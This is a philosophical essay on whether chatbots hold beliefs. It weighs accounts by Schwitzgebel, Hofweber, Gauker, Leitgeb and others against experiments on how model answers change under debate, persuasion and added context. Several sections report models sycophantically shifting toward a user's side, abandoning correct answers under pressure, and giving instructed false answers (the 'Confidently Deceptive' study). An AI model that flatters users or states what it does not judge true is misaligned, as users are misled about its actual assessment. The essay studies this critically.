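The results are the same on both interpretations, so the chatbot would choose the same checks, even if the checks differed in cost. But R1 is true on the even-handed interpretation and false on the biased one. An observer could try to tell which interpretation is right by offering the same prize for correctly naming any of the three faults. The chatbot should name the battery on the even-handed interpretation and have no preference on the biased one. This test works only if the chatbot values the prize equally whichever fault it names, which is another assumption about its desires.

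Interpretationists can appeal to simplicity here. The biased interpretation assumes an unexplained bias towards battery faults and makes the chatbot's "probably" misleading. Both points count against it unless there is independent evidence of bias. It would be much more plausible, for example, if a company that sells batteries had trained the chatbot.

Several interpretations may still do equally well after all the evidence is in. One response is to accept a belief report only if it is true on all of them. In the example with credences of 0.6 and 0.95, this would allow R1 and leave R2 unsettled. Similar ties arise for people, but someone interpreting a stranger can start from needs that nearly all people share. It is less clear what an interpreter should assume a chatbot wants.

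### Truth and coherence as standards

Interpreters look for beliefs that are mostly true and consistent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such standards apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

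Hofweber and colleagues argue that belief differs from other representational states in having truth as its standard of correctness. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake. If she believes it and it's false, something is wrong with her belief, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. A base model's internal states have a different standard, because its training aims only at predicting text. Even if it builds a detailed model of the world, a simpler, false one might help it predict text better, and using that one would not be a mistake by the standard of its training. They therefore conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs.

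Post-training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the function of the states that produce those answers. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text that people selected for being true, might have the same effect. Training it on text that was accurate by accident would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. R1 would therefore be false of a base model that continued the user's message with "It's probably the battery", but might be true of a chatbot whose training rewarded truth.

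Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this argument. The people who rate a model's answers can only reward what they take to be true. If raters also prefer answers that agree with them, the resulting states may have a mixture of functions. Hofweber and colleagues leave for further work the question of how much truth has to matter in training before a state counts as a belief.

The same reasoning applies to consistency. If one forum post blames a battery for a breakdown and another blames a starter, a base model that reproduces both is performing its function. A chatbot whose function is to produce truths about the world ought not to endorse both, because contradictory claims can't both be true. Inconsistent answers from such a chatbot might therefore be signs of irrational beliefs. An interpretationist can also tolerate some irrationality, but too much would leave no good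 interpretation, and so no beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's credence. They ask, "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", to get as(p). The corresponding total for "no", "never" and other forms of dissent is ds(p). Then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a chatbot that has read the user's message would assent to "the battery is at fault" with a probability of 0.42 and dissent with a probability of 0.28. The remaining 0.30 is for answers that do neither, so it is left out, and the chatbot's credence is 0.42/0.70, or 0.6. That is enough for R1 on the clause Yalcin's semantics suggests. This account is close to Kripke's idea linking belief to a disposition to assent, but it allows for degrees.

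Hofweber and colleagues exclude answers that comment on the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that p", so that they can ask whether those comments match the model's credence. "It's probably the battery" would presumably be excluded too. Excluding such answers helps to avoid circularity but creates a problem for cautious chatbots. If a chatbot hedged nine times in ten, assented with a probability of 0.06 and dissented with a probability of 0.04, its credence would still come out at 0.6, but would depend entirely on answers it rarely gave. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the measure also assumes the model isn't lying.

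### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is the pattern of behaviour and reactions that an interpreter would use as evidence for it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts typically do, whatever kind of brain produces those dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and so on. These dispositions hold other things being equal, since a believer might keep quiet in front of a friend who had just bought a pair.

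Schwitzgebel's main argument starts from why people care what others believe. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture. Someone could reserve "believes" for Trina and invent "schmelieves" for Jordan. But people choosing a birthday present for either of them would still need a word for what the two have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be more useful. Representationalists, who think belief requires an inner representation with the right causal role, would object that this word leaves out what makes Trina act as she does. Schwitzgebel replies that explanations with "because" don't always cite a hidden cause of that kind. For example, people say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

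For machines, he introduces belief*, a state that depends only on behavioural dispositions and on cognitive ones that can be described in terms of behaviour. He suggests five conditions under which a language model might believe* that p. With "It's probably the battery" as p, they work like this:

1. When asked directly about p, the model consistently outputs p or something similar. The user asks for the likeliest fault in several different ways, and the answer is the battery each time.
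2. It frequently outputs p when p is relevant to something else it is writing. A message it drafts to the garage mentions that the battery is probably at fault.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of p, the negation of something that plainly follows from p, or a claim of ignorance about p. It doesn't tell the user that it's probably the starter, or that it has no idea which fault is likeliest.
4. If p and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs that as well or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later. It recommends a battery test before an expensive repair to the starter, for example, if it also believes* that people should test the likeliest part first.
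5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless evidence against p appears. Bright headlights can change the diagnosis, but the colour of the car shouldn't.

The condition about ignorance separates R1 from R2. If p is "It's the battery", outputs such as "It could be something else" and "I can't be certain" naturally read as admissions that the chatbot doesn't know whether p, but they are consistent with R1. A chatbot that keeps hedging may therefore believe* that it's probably the battery without believing* that it is.

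The condition about inference needs care when p contains "probably". In the earlier example, the chance of dim headlights is 0.9 if the battery is at fault and 0.1 otherwise. The overall chance is 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so the chatbot could correctly output that the headlights are probably dim. If the chance with a weak battery were only 0.7, the overall chance would be 0.46. The chatbot would then be right not to predict dim headlights, even if it thought that the battery was probably at fault and that weak batteries usually dim headlights.

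In early 2025, Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs. Sometimes it preferred one, sometimes the other, and sometimes it expressed no preference unless he pressed it. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one answer it began with iron, correctly worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, called that iron too, and then correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that it was probably not right to ascribe beliefs* to the models on either subject.

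These results are old, and the two examples may not hold up equally well in newer models. Better reasoning could make a model reliable about manganese, because there is a correct answer, but no facts require it to settle on waffles or eggs. Like a person who doesn't care about breakfast, a model that gave a different preference each time might have no belief* on the matter.

Even in 2025, Schwitzgebel found models very stable on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, and thought that this was probably enough for belief*. He directs readers to *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026), by Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla, for a qualification. The case for belief* is weaker when a chatbot diagnoses a particular car. The chatbot may reliably output that weak batteries often stop cars from starting, but it has to apply this to the details the user provides and keep using the result for the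 rest of the thread.

Schwitzgebel requires an ascription of belief* to be good enough for the purpose at hand, but he doesn't set an exact threshold. R2 may be enough for a user who only wants to know which part the chatbot will discuss next, but someone deciding whether to pay for a new battery needs the hedge.

### Consciousness and in-between believers

Belief* leaves out conscious experience, which Schwitzgebel's "liberal" dispositionalism includes in belief. On his account, the relevant dispositions include feeling surprised when a prediction fails or silently thinking "it must be the battery". People care about a friend's private reaction to a present as well as what she says when she opens it. Schwitzgebel therefore holds that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case, with one important part of the pattern that makes up belief but not another.

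He supports this with cases in which experience and behaviour do not match. Intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves exactly like someone who hates plaid dungarees but experiences nothing at all. They are more clearly against ascribing the belief if the being is secretly delighted by the dungarees, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet when it sees them. Most people would still ascribe the belief to a person who is paralysed, because the paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour.

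Schwitzgebel thought that scientific and popular opinion at the time of writing were both strongly against the view that AI systems were meaningfully conscious, though he expected that consensus to break. If the chatbot meets the five conditions but is not conscious, it is a clear case of belief*, but R1 is neither plainly true nor plainly false on his account. Someone who thinks belief does not require conscious experience could accept R1 outright on the same evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also separates the question of belief from the question of consciousness, and recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness to language models than about ascribing beliefs and desires.

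Schwitzgebel expects ordinary speakers to drop the asterisk. His example is a robot nursing assistant that has put a client's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while it is away, and at pill time it goes to the drawer and says, "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" People would naturally explain this by saying that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. If they talk this way often enough, "believes" may come to mean what "believes*" means now. R1 could then be literally true without any change in the chatbot, but the neighbour would learn less from it, because she could no longer infer anything about the chatbot's experience from the verb.

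### Speaking on the chatbot's behalf

On Gauker's communicative conception, to attribute a belief to someone is to make an assertion on that person's behalf. *Mental State Attribution for Interactionism* (Tooming, 2016) gives the example of X asserting that there is a new Chinese restaurant in town, and Y passing this on by saying that X believes there is one. Because the theory explains belief reports in terms of assertion, disquotation is the basic case of belief reporting and does not need to be justified as an inference to a hidden state.

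A reporter could also just repeat what X said, but Gauker suggests that "believes" is useful when the speaker's authority or reliability is in doubt. This use suits chatbots well. When the user tells her neighbour, "The chatbot thinks it's probably the battery", she brings the diagnosis into the conversation without vouching for it. The neighbour can reply, "No, it's out of fuel", and disagree with the diagnosis just as if the chatbot had been there to give it.

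People can also assert something on behalf of someone who has not asserted it. Tooming's example is a person who says that all races are equal but regularly discriminates. It may be appropriate to assert on that person's behalf that the races are not equal, since this fits the person's behaviour better than their words do. Similarly, if a chatbot output "It's probably the battery" but used its tools to order a new starter and book someone to fit it, a reporter might do better to say that it thinks the problem is the starter.

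It is less obvious that anyone can speak on behalf of a chatbot. A lawyer speaks for a client who can instruct her, correct her and be bound by what she says. The chatbot can at least produce a correction. If the user asks, "So you think it's the battery?" and it answers, "Probably, but I'd test it first", the user has a reason to prefer R1 to R2. A plain "yes" would be harder to interpret, because chatbots may agree with whatever a user suggests. But the neighbour cannot easily hold the chatbot responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, assertion requires a speaker that others can sanction, so the user would be making an assertion on behalf of a chatbot that could not have made one itself.

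Gauker's view can allow for this if speaking on someone's behalf means treating them *as if* they had made an assertion. Tooming describes attributing beliefs in these terms and adds that people do it for practical reasons as well as for accuracy. For example, they sometimes attribute something ridiculous to an opponent to damage her reputation. When accuracy is the aim, the reporter has to respect the other party's dispositions. R1 then seems appropriate if the chatbot would keep giving that diagnosis when asked. R2 usually would not be, because it contributes a stronger claim than the chatbot's words did, although Tooming notes that a report need not match the original speech act exactly.

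Tooming objects that Gauker ties the attribution of beliefs too closely to language. Some people with severely impaired grammar can still attribute mental states to others, so Tooming extends the account to gestures and other non-verbal communication. This objection concerns the person making the report, so it does not affect the user, who speaks English. But on Gauker's account, R1 may be an appropriate thing for her to say even if the chatbot contains nothing that a representationalist would recognise as a belief. If the neighbour wants to know whether it has such a belief, the user cannot find the answer in the communicative account.

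### Fictionalism and anti-realism about belief

Belief reports may be useful fictions rather than descriptions of hidden inner states. Mallory's make-believe account applies only to chatbots, but Adam Toon defends fictionalism about people's mental states as well in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). On his view, talk of beliefs treats people as if they had something like written or spoken sentences inside them, and this metaphor can help us understand what people do even if nobody has such sentences.

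This removes one contrast between the chatbot and the mechanic. On Mallory's account, "The mechanic thinks it's the battery" could be literally true while R1 was true only within a game. For Toon, both reports would involve a metaphor. The case for the report about the mechanic may still be stronger, because the metaphor helps explain much more of what she does, and for much longer.

Krzysztof Posłajko defends anti-realism about belief in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). As Schwitzgebel describes it, Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief involves stored inner states that cause behaviour. If there are no such states, he thinks the concept is misleading and needs revising, but people still have beliefs and belief reports can still be true and useful. He also regards the concept as open to serious changes of meaning. Schwitzgebel argues that Posłajko should therefore welcome extending it to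 robots and language models, but Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing.

If the case for extending "thinks" to chatbots depends on usefulness, it matters who is using the word. R1 is convenient for the user, who read the exchange and knows that the diagnosis rests on two sentences about her car. The neighbour may expect the stability and care that "thinks" normally suggests when said of a mechanic. The new use could help people who know chatbots well but mislead everyone else, at least until they learned what to expect.

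Schwitzgebel disagrees with Posłajko about the ordinary concept of belief. He suspects it has conflicting strands, some treating beliefs as hidden causes and others as surface patterns. If he is right, the user and the neighbour could use "thinks" competently and still disagree about R1, even if they agreed on everything the chatbot does.

### The case for restraint and the case against it

Shanahan argued for restraint in *Talking About Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022. When someone gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he says, they are really asking which words are likely to come next in text of the kind it was trained on. "Neil Armstrong" answers that question, and readers can learn something about the Moon landing from it. For Shanahan, a system has beliefs about the world in the fullest sense only if it can update them appropriately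 on evidence from the world. A bare model has no access to such evidence outside the text, so R1 would be false of it.

Shanahan is more willing to attribute beliefs to larger systems that contain a language model. A system that consults outside sources can check its outputs against them, and a robot that can look at and handle things can check more. On this view, R1 would gain some support if the chatbot read 11.5 volts from the car's onboard computer, and more if a robot tested the battery, found it healthy and moved on to the starter. Hofweber and colleagues also give weight to cameras, but because they think perception can give a model's states the function of being true, whereas Shanahan is concerned with whether the system can find out that it is wrong.

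An ordinary chat falls between these cases. The user can look at the headlights and type in what she sees, and the chatbot can revise its diagnosis. This is evidence from the world, but the chatbot depends on her to supply it and can't check it. People often rely on others in the same way, as when a mechanic gives advice over the phone. But the mechanic has handled many cars and could come and look at this one.

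Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and add assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. For example, if answering a question involves knowing something, and knowing it involves believing it, then a system that answers questions has beliefs. They don't base the argument on functionalism or on any account of what happens inside the model.

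In the battery case, the argument would start from "The chatbot answered the user's question" and conclude that the chatbot believes what it answered. Since the answer was "It's probably the battery", the argument would support R1 but not R2. The difficult step is from answering to knowing or believing, because a quiz contestant can answer with a guess and an actor can answer another character's question on stage. Cappelen and Dever need "answers" to describe more than producing suitable words, and a critic will say that nobody has observed anything more.

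They anticipate the reply that people who say ChatGPT answers or understands questions are speaking loosely or pretending. They consider, among other things, whether speakers take the description back when pressed, as someone who has said "It's three o'clock" will concede that it is really two minutes past. If the user doesn't take R1 back, that helps to show that the user means it literally. It doesn't show that R1 is true, because people can sincerely mean a description literally and still be mistaken.

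Hofweber and colleagues find a simpler argument from knowledge to belief too quick. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that nobody observes a dictionary answering questions, correcting itself or asking what the user meant. The difference is real, but relying on it makes the case for R1 depend on a wider pattern of behaviour, as it does for interpretationists and dispositionalists.

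Cappelen and Dever also attack two common sceptical arguments. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the claim that a model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is woven fibres, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They add that poor performance is not in itself evidence that a system has no mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence.

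The point about performance applies to the claim that chatbots have no beliefs at all. It does less to defend R1, which attributes one particular belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be confused about manganese and still have stable beliefs about Paris, but its confusion was a reason to deny that it had a settled view about which element was two places along. Similarly, a child who says "dog" and "cat" at random when shown the same picture has a mind, but her parents would be wrong to report that she thinks it's a dog.

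## Experiments that change the context and ask again

Schwitzgebel's fifth condition for belief* requires a model's answers to stay fairly stable unless contrary evidence turns up. Researchers test this by asking a model a question, adding text to its context window, and asking again. If the answer changes, the model may have revised its view, taken on a role, or given in to pressure to give that answer. Sampling can also produce a different answer by chance.

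Chance is the easiest of these to measure, because the researcher only has to repeat the question with nothing added. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports three runs of one experiment on persuasive arguments for each of eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs for 89.8% of the items, and any two of its runs agreed on at least 92.8%. MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 58.5% of the items, and some pairs of its runs agreed on little more than 71%. If 25% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers on such a task changed after it read an essay, chance alone could explain the changes, but the same percentage for GPT-5.5 would be hard to explain by chance.

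### Discussion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after the models debated, faced persuasion, read long texts or did research on the web. The paper uses "beliefs" to mean a model's answers and actions, and leaves its internal states for later work.

The debates paired models from different companies and covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to assemble but not the permits for amplified sound and projections, and the model has to decide whether the city should let the show go ahead. The instructions told each model that its partner would start with an opposing view and that it could argue for its own. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of discussion, and 72.7% when its partner's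 task was to persuade it by supplying facts.

In the reading task, the model summarised texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Although nobody argued with it, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading texts from the opposing position.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed. They either asked a model what it would do or gave it software tools and a job. In one job, the model acted as a border checkpoint officer who could inspect applications and had to approve or deny each one. Another model then judged which political position the decision implied. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

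| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

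The models' actions changed as well as their answers, which counts against the idea that they were only changing their words. But the percentages do not show that the two changed together. If GPT-5 changed its answer about the street artists and its action in some other dilemma, both of its figures would go up even though no new opinion had guided its action. The actions are also hard to interpret. In the published border example, the model turned away an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. An officer who wanted looser controls might have done the same because the rules required it.

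All six models date from 2025 and have successors, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. It is also unclear why the answers changed, because Geng and colleagues describe no control in which a model answers twice with nothing in between, which would measure how often answers change by chance. On the political questions, chance probably explains little of the 13.5% of answers that GPT-5 changed after reading, since it changed only 1.7% after doing web research, and chance would have affected those answers too. Chance could explain more of the changes on the debate questions, because Geng and colleagues chose ones on which models disagreed. A model may be close to undecided on such a question, and then sampling alone could change its answer.

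The form of the question may have exaggerated the changes. Models had to pick one of two statements and were told "DO NOT hedge your answer". A chatbot whose credence that it's the battery fell only from 0.51 to 0.49 would therefore have to switch from "It's the battery" to "It isn't". Some of GPT-5's changes were larger, though. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, its ratings moved by an average of 29.2 points towards the other side after the debate.

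The discussion may also have given the models a role to play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared models instructed to support or oppose a claim with models that simply discussed it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. The position a model ends with can therefore depend on both the role it was given and how well it keeps to a role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the apparent beliefs in Geng and colleagues' results reflect a fundamental change in the model or only its current role.

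Reading leaves less room for role-play, and the answers generally moved towards the politics of the text, which chance would not explain. But Geng and colleagues could not trace the movement to particular information. For each survey question, they replaced up to 200 of the most closely related sentences with a redaction mark. With 200 sentences redacted from a set of conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on the ten topics in this test. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than its specific information on the topic. However, they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which they acknowledge can miss deeper kinds of relevance. For example, a passage about distrusting government might give a reader a reason to oppose gun control without mentioning guns.

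### Arguments and pressure

Changes of political opinion are hard to assess because there is no agreed correct answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. After a model answered correctly, it was given an argument, written earlier by the same model or a different one, for a wrong option. Seven frontier models gave up their correct answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of these challenges.

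A misleading argument can be a reason to change one's mind, so some of these changes might have been reasonable. Other results suggest that something besides the quality of the reasoning influenced the models. On average, they changed their answers about as often after short arguments as after long ones, although length affected some models. Every model changed its answer more often when the argument appeared under its own name, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Someone who finds her own notes defending another answer has some reason to reconsider, but her name doesn't make the argument any stronger.

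Many changes also come early. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested six older models, 61.8% of the changes under persuasion came at the first attempt. Geng and colleagues likewise found that answers changed early in a conversation, though actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The six models in the 2026 paper differed greatly in how often they kept their original answer throughout a conversation. GPT-4o-mini did so in 65% of its conversations (2,282 of 3,488), but the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B did so in only 9% (231 of 2,704).

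A model may also change its answer because it is revealing an opinion it had withheld. Kripke's stronger principle excludes reticent speakers for this reason. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested ten models in five-turn conversations with users who took different sides, and used another model to classify each response. The model's position stayed the same in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63 cases). Reticence could explain these changes, but the models tended to move towards whichever side the user took, which compliance explains better.

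Added text can affect a model's answer even when it contains no new information and nobody is pressing for a change. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered factual questions, then answered them again with a sentence placed before each question. A false sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the sentence was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer, which gave the model no reason to revise that answer.

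### How the user words a claim

If a model treats what a user tells it as evidence, it should give more weight to a confident claim than to a guess. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* tests this with more than 3,400 false claims, each worded in 19 ways. Some wordings are hedged ("The capital of France might be London"), some cite an authority, and some are commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"). The 18 models tested come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and are small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters.

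After each claim, the researchers ask whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They count a model as accepting the claim only if it answers no to the first question and yes to the second. This excludes a model that says yes to everything.

Commands, formal language and appeals to authority were especially persuasive on average across the models. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive. Larger models accepted fewer of the false claims than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions accepted fewer than base models.

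Hedges have a weak effect, as one would expect if the models were weighing testimony, since speakers say "might" when they are unsure. The strong effect of commands is harder to explain this way, because "Remember that London is the capital of France" offers no more evidence than "The capital of France is London". A model that goes along with the command may be following an instruction. The problem is clearest with another of the wordings, "Suppose London is the capital of France". A person who then agreed that London was the capital would be answering within the supposition, and nobody would report that she believed it. A researcher cannot tell from the two questions whether a model is answering in this way or has changed its mind.

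### Asking in a fresh context

Researchers can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of a conversation by presenting the same evidence without the conversation. *BayesBench* (2026) does this in tests of how models update probabilities. In one condition, the model receives observations one at a time, and its responses stay in the context window. In the other, each question comes in a fresh prompt that lists all the observations so far. *BayesBench* also rotates the order of the possible answers so that a preference for option A cancels out.

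In the car example, the conversational version would have the chatbot answer "It's probably the battery" before the user mentioned the bright headlights. The fresh version would mention the headlights from the start. If the chatbot blamed the starter in the fresh version but still blamed the battery in the conversation, its earlier answer would have kept it from changing its diagnosis. The same method could show whether GPT-5 would find its debating partner's arguments convincing without ten rounds of its own replies in its context.

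In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's rating of an answer depends on the instruction that produced the answer. They told models to give false answers and to rate, in the same response, how likely each answer was to be correct. Then, in a fresh context, they showed the same model the question and its answer, without the instruction or the earlier rating, and asked for a new rating. The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

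The ratings stayed low after the instruction was removed. In the original context, a model could have rated its answer as unlikely simply because the instruction called for a false one, but that can't explain the second rating. This supports treating the false answer as compliance with the instruction. If a user told a chatbot to blame the starter and it did, but it rated the starter as an unlikely cause both then and in a new thread, "The chatbot thinks it's the starter" would be a bad report.

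The test is less informative about what the model had available while it was writing the answer. A model can recognise an obviously false answer whenever it sees one, so a low rating in the fresh context could be a new assessment. Asad and colleagues also point out that the model can still see the answer, which may contain evidence that it is false, and that a model's rating does not directly establish an internal belief.

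### How stable a belief has to be

Nobody expects a believer to hold on to an opinion whatever happens, so these results need some standard for how much stability is enough. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, proposes one that links belief to probability. A claim is stable if its probability stays above a threshold on the supposition of anything compatible with it. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* gives the definition in symbols, with a threshold r of at least one half:

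X is stable if and only if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has nonzero probability.

In the earlier example, the chatbot gives the battery a probability of 0.6, the starter 0.3 and the fuse 0.1. Supposing that the starter is sound raises the battery's probability to 0.86 (0.6 ÷ 0.7), and supposing that the fuse is sound raises it to 0.67 (0.6 ÷ 0.9). No supposition that leaves the battery as a possible cause takes its probability below 0.6, so "It's the battery" is stable when r is one half. One half is also the threshold in Yalcin's clause for "probably", so R1 would stay true on any of these suppositions.

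The result changes if the possibilities include the state of the headlights. With the chances used earlier, dim headlights have a probability of 0.9 if the battery has failed and 0.1 otherwise, which gives six possibilities:

| Fault | Headlights dim | Headlights bright |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Starter | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Fuse | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Bright headlights are unlikely with a bad battery but compatible with one. If we suppose they are bright, the battery's probability falls to 0.14, as it did when the user reported them, so "It's the battery" is no longer stable. The stronger claim "It's the battery and the headlights are dim" is stable, even though its probability is only 0.54. It describes a single possibility, so any supposition compatible with it leaves that possibility open, and ruling out others can only raise its probability. Bright headlights contradict the stronger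 claim, so the definition of stability doesn't require testing the claim against them.

In Leitgeb's theory, the strongest claim someone believes is stable, and she also believes whatever follows from it. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that a strongest stable claim always exists when there are finitely many possibilities. If that claim fixes what the chatbot believes, it believes that the headlights are dim, although the user hasn't mentioned them. It also believes that the battery is at fault, which makes R2 true, even though "It's the battery" fails the test on its own. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains, the suppositions that matter for belief must be compatible with everything the agent believes. The supposition that the headlights are bright therefore doesn't count, because the chatbot believes they are dim.

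Even an irrelevant detail can change whether R2 is true. If we leave out the headlights and assume that the car is equally likely to be blue or red, whatever has failed, the battery's 0.6 divides into 0.3 for each colour. The battery's probability then falls to 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) if we suppose that either the car is blue and the battery has failed, or something else has failed. "It's the battery" is therefore not stable, and the strongest stable claim is only that it's the battery or the starter. R2 would be true if the chatbot ignored the colour and false if it took the colour into account, even though its credence in the battery would be 0.6 in both cases. A reporter would need to know which possibilities the chatbot distinguishes, and can't tell that from its answer.

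*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the stability condition, partly because it puts implausible limits on what people can believe. It also emphasises that the condition relates probabilities, possibilities and thresholds at a single time. The theory therefore concerns what a chatbot's present credences imply under a supposition, while the experiments measure what it outputs after receiving new text. "It's the battery" could be stable in Leitgeb's sense for a chatbot even if the chatbot gave it up as soon as the user objected.

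### Measuring stability in models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt Leitgeb's condition and compare the result with what models do under pressure. Instead of requiring a belief to survive every supposition, they count how many it survives:

stability of P = (number of statements x for which P stays above the threshold, given x) ÷ (number of statements x that the model does not reject)

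They estimate these probabilities with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and sorts statements into true, false and neither. To estimate the probability of P given x, they apply the probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P". The threshold is the lowest probability the probe gives to any statement it counts as a belief. Because there are three categories, the threshold can be little more than one third, which is lower than Leitgeb allows.

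The 12 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Typical scores were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so two beliefs can be equally probable on their own but differ in stability. In the paper's illustration, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo less stable.

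But many of the suppositions have no bearing on the belief. Some are about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Supposing that this is true gives no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. If the probability of the claim about Surat falls anyway, the unrelated words have probably interfered with the model's processing or with the probe's reading of it.

For the test under pressure, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs of similar probability but different stability. Each model judged a statement true or false and then faced three challenges from a user who disagreed. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, and in 24 of the 36 the 95% confidence interval included zero. The measure also counts rises in confidence as movement, so it doesn't show how often a model gave in. A belief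 that no challenge could move might still be wrong, so Dies and colleagues advise against treating stability as a score to maximise.

The earlier *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measured answers directly. It gave 21 open models a list of 100 statements, then asked whether a separate, true statement was true, false or neither. Some lists came from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others described invented things like Norminsk. The models often stopped calling true statements true, generally more often after the invented statements than after the fictional ones. In many cases, a model stopped accepting more than half of the true statements it had accepted without a list.

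The researchers took each model's most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the withdrawals, but a change of setting might. A hundred sentences about places that don't exist could suggest that the questions are about an imaginary world, and "neither true nor false" would then be a sensible answer about a real city. The measure counts both that answer and "false" as withdrawals. Familiar fiction would be easier to recognise and set aside, which fits its weaker effect.

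### Changes that would defeat a report about a person

Most philosophers would still accept a report of what someone believed if she later changed her mind for a reason. According to Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, it is widely held that a mental state must respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. If a woman read a long political book and then answered a quarter of the survey questions differently, reports of her earlier opinions would be out of date but not wrong.

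A report that a mechanic thinks the battery is at fault would also be accurate if she gave in to a persistent colleague but blamed the battery again the next day, when the colleague was elsewhere. It would still be accurate if her employer told her to blame the starter and she privately admitted that the starter was unlikely to be the problem.

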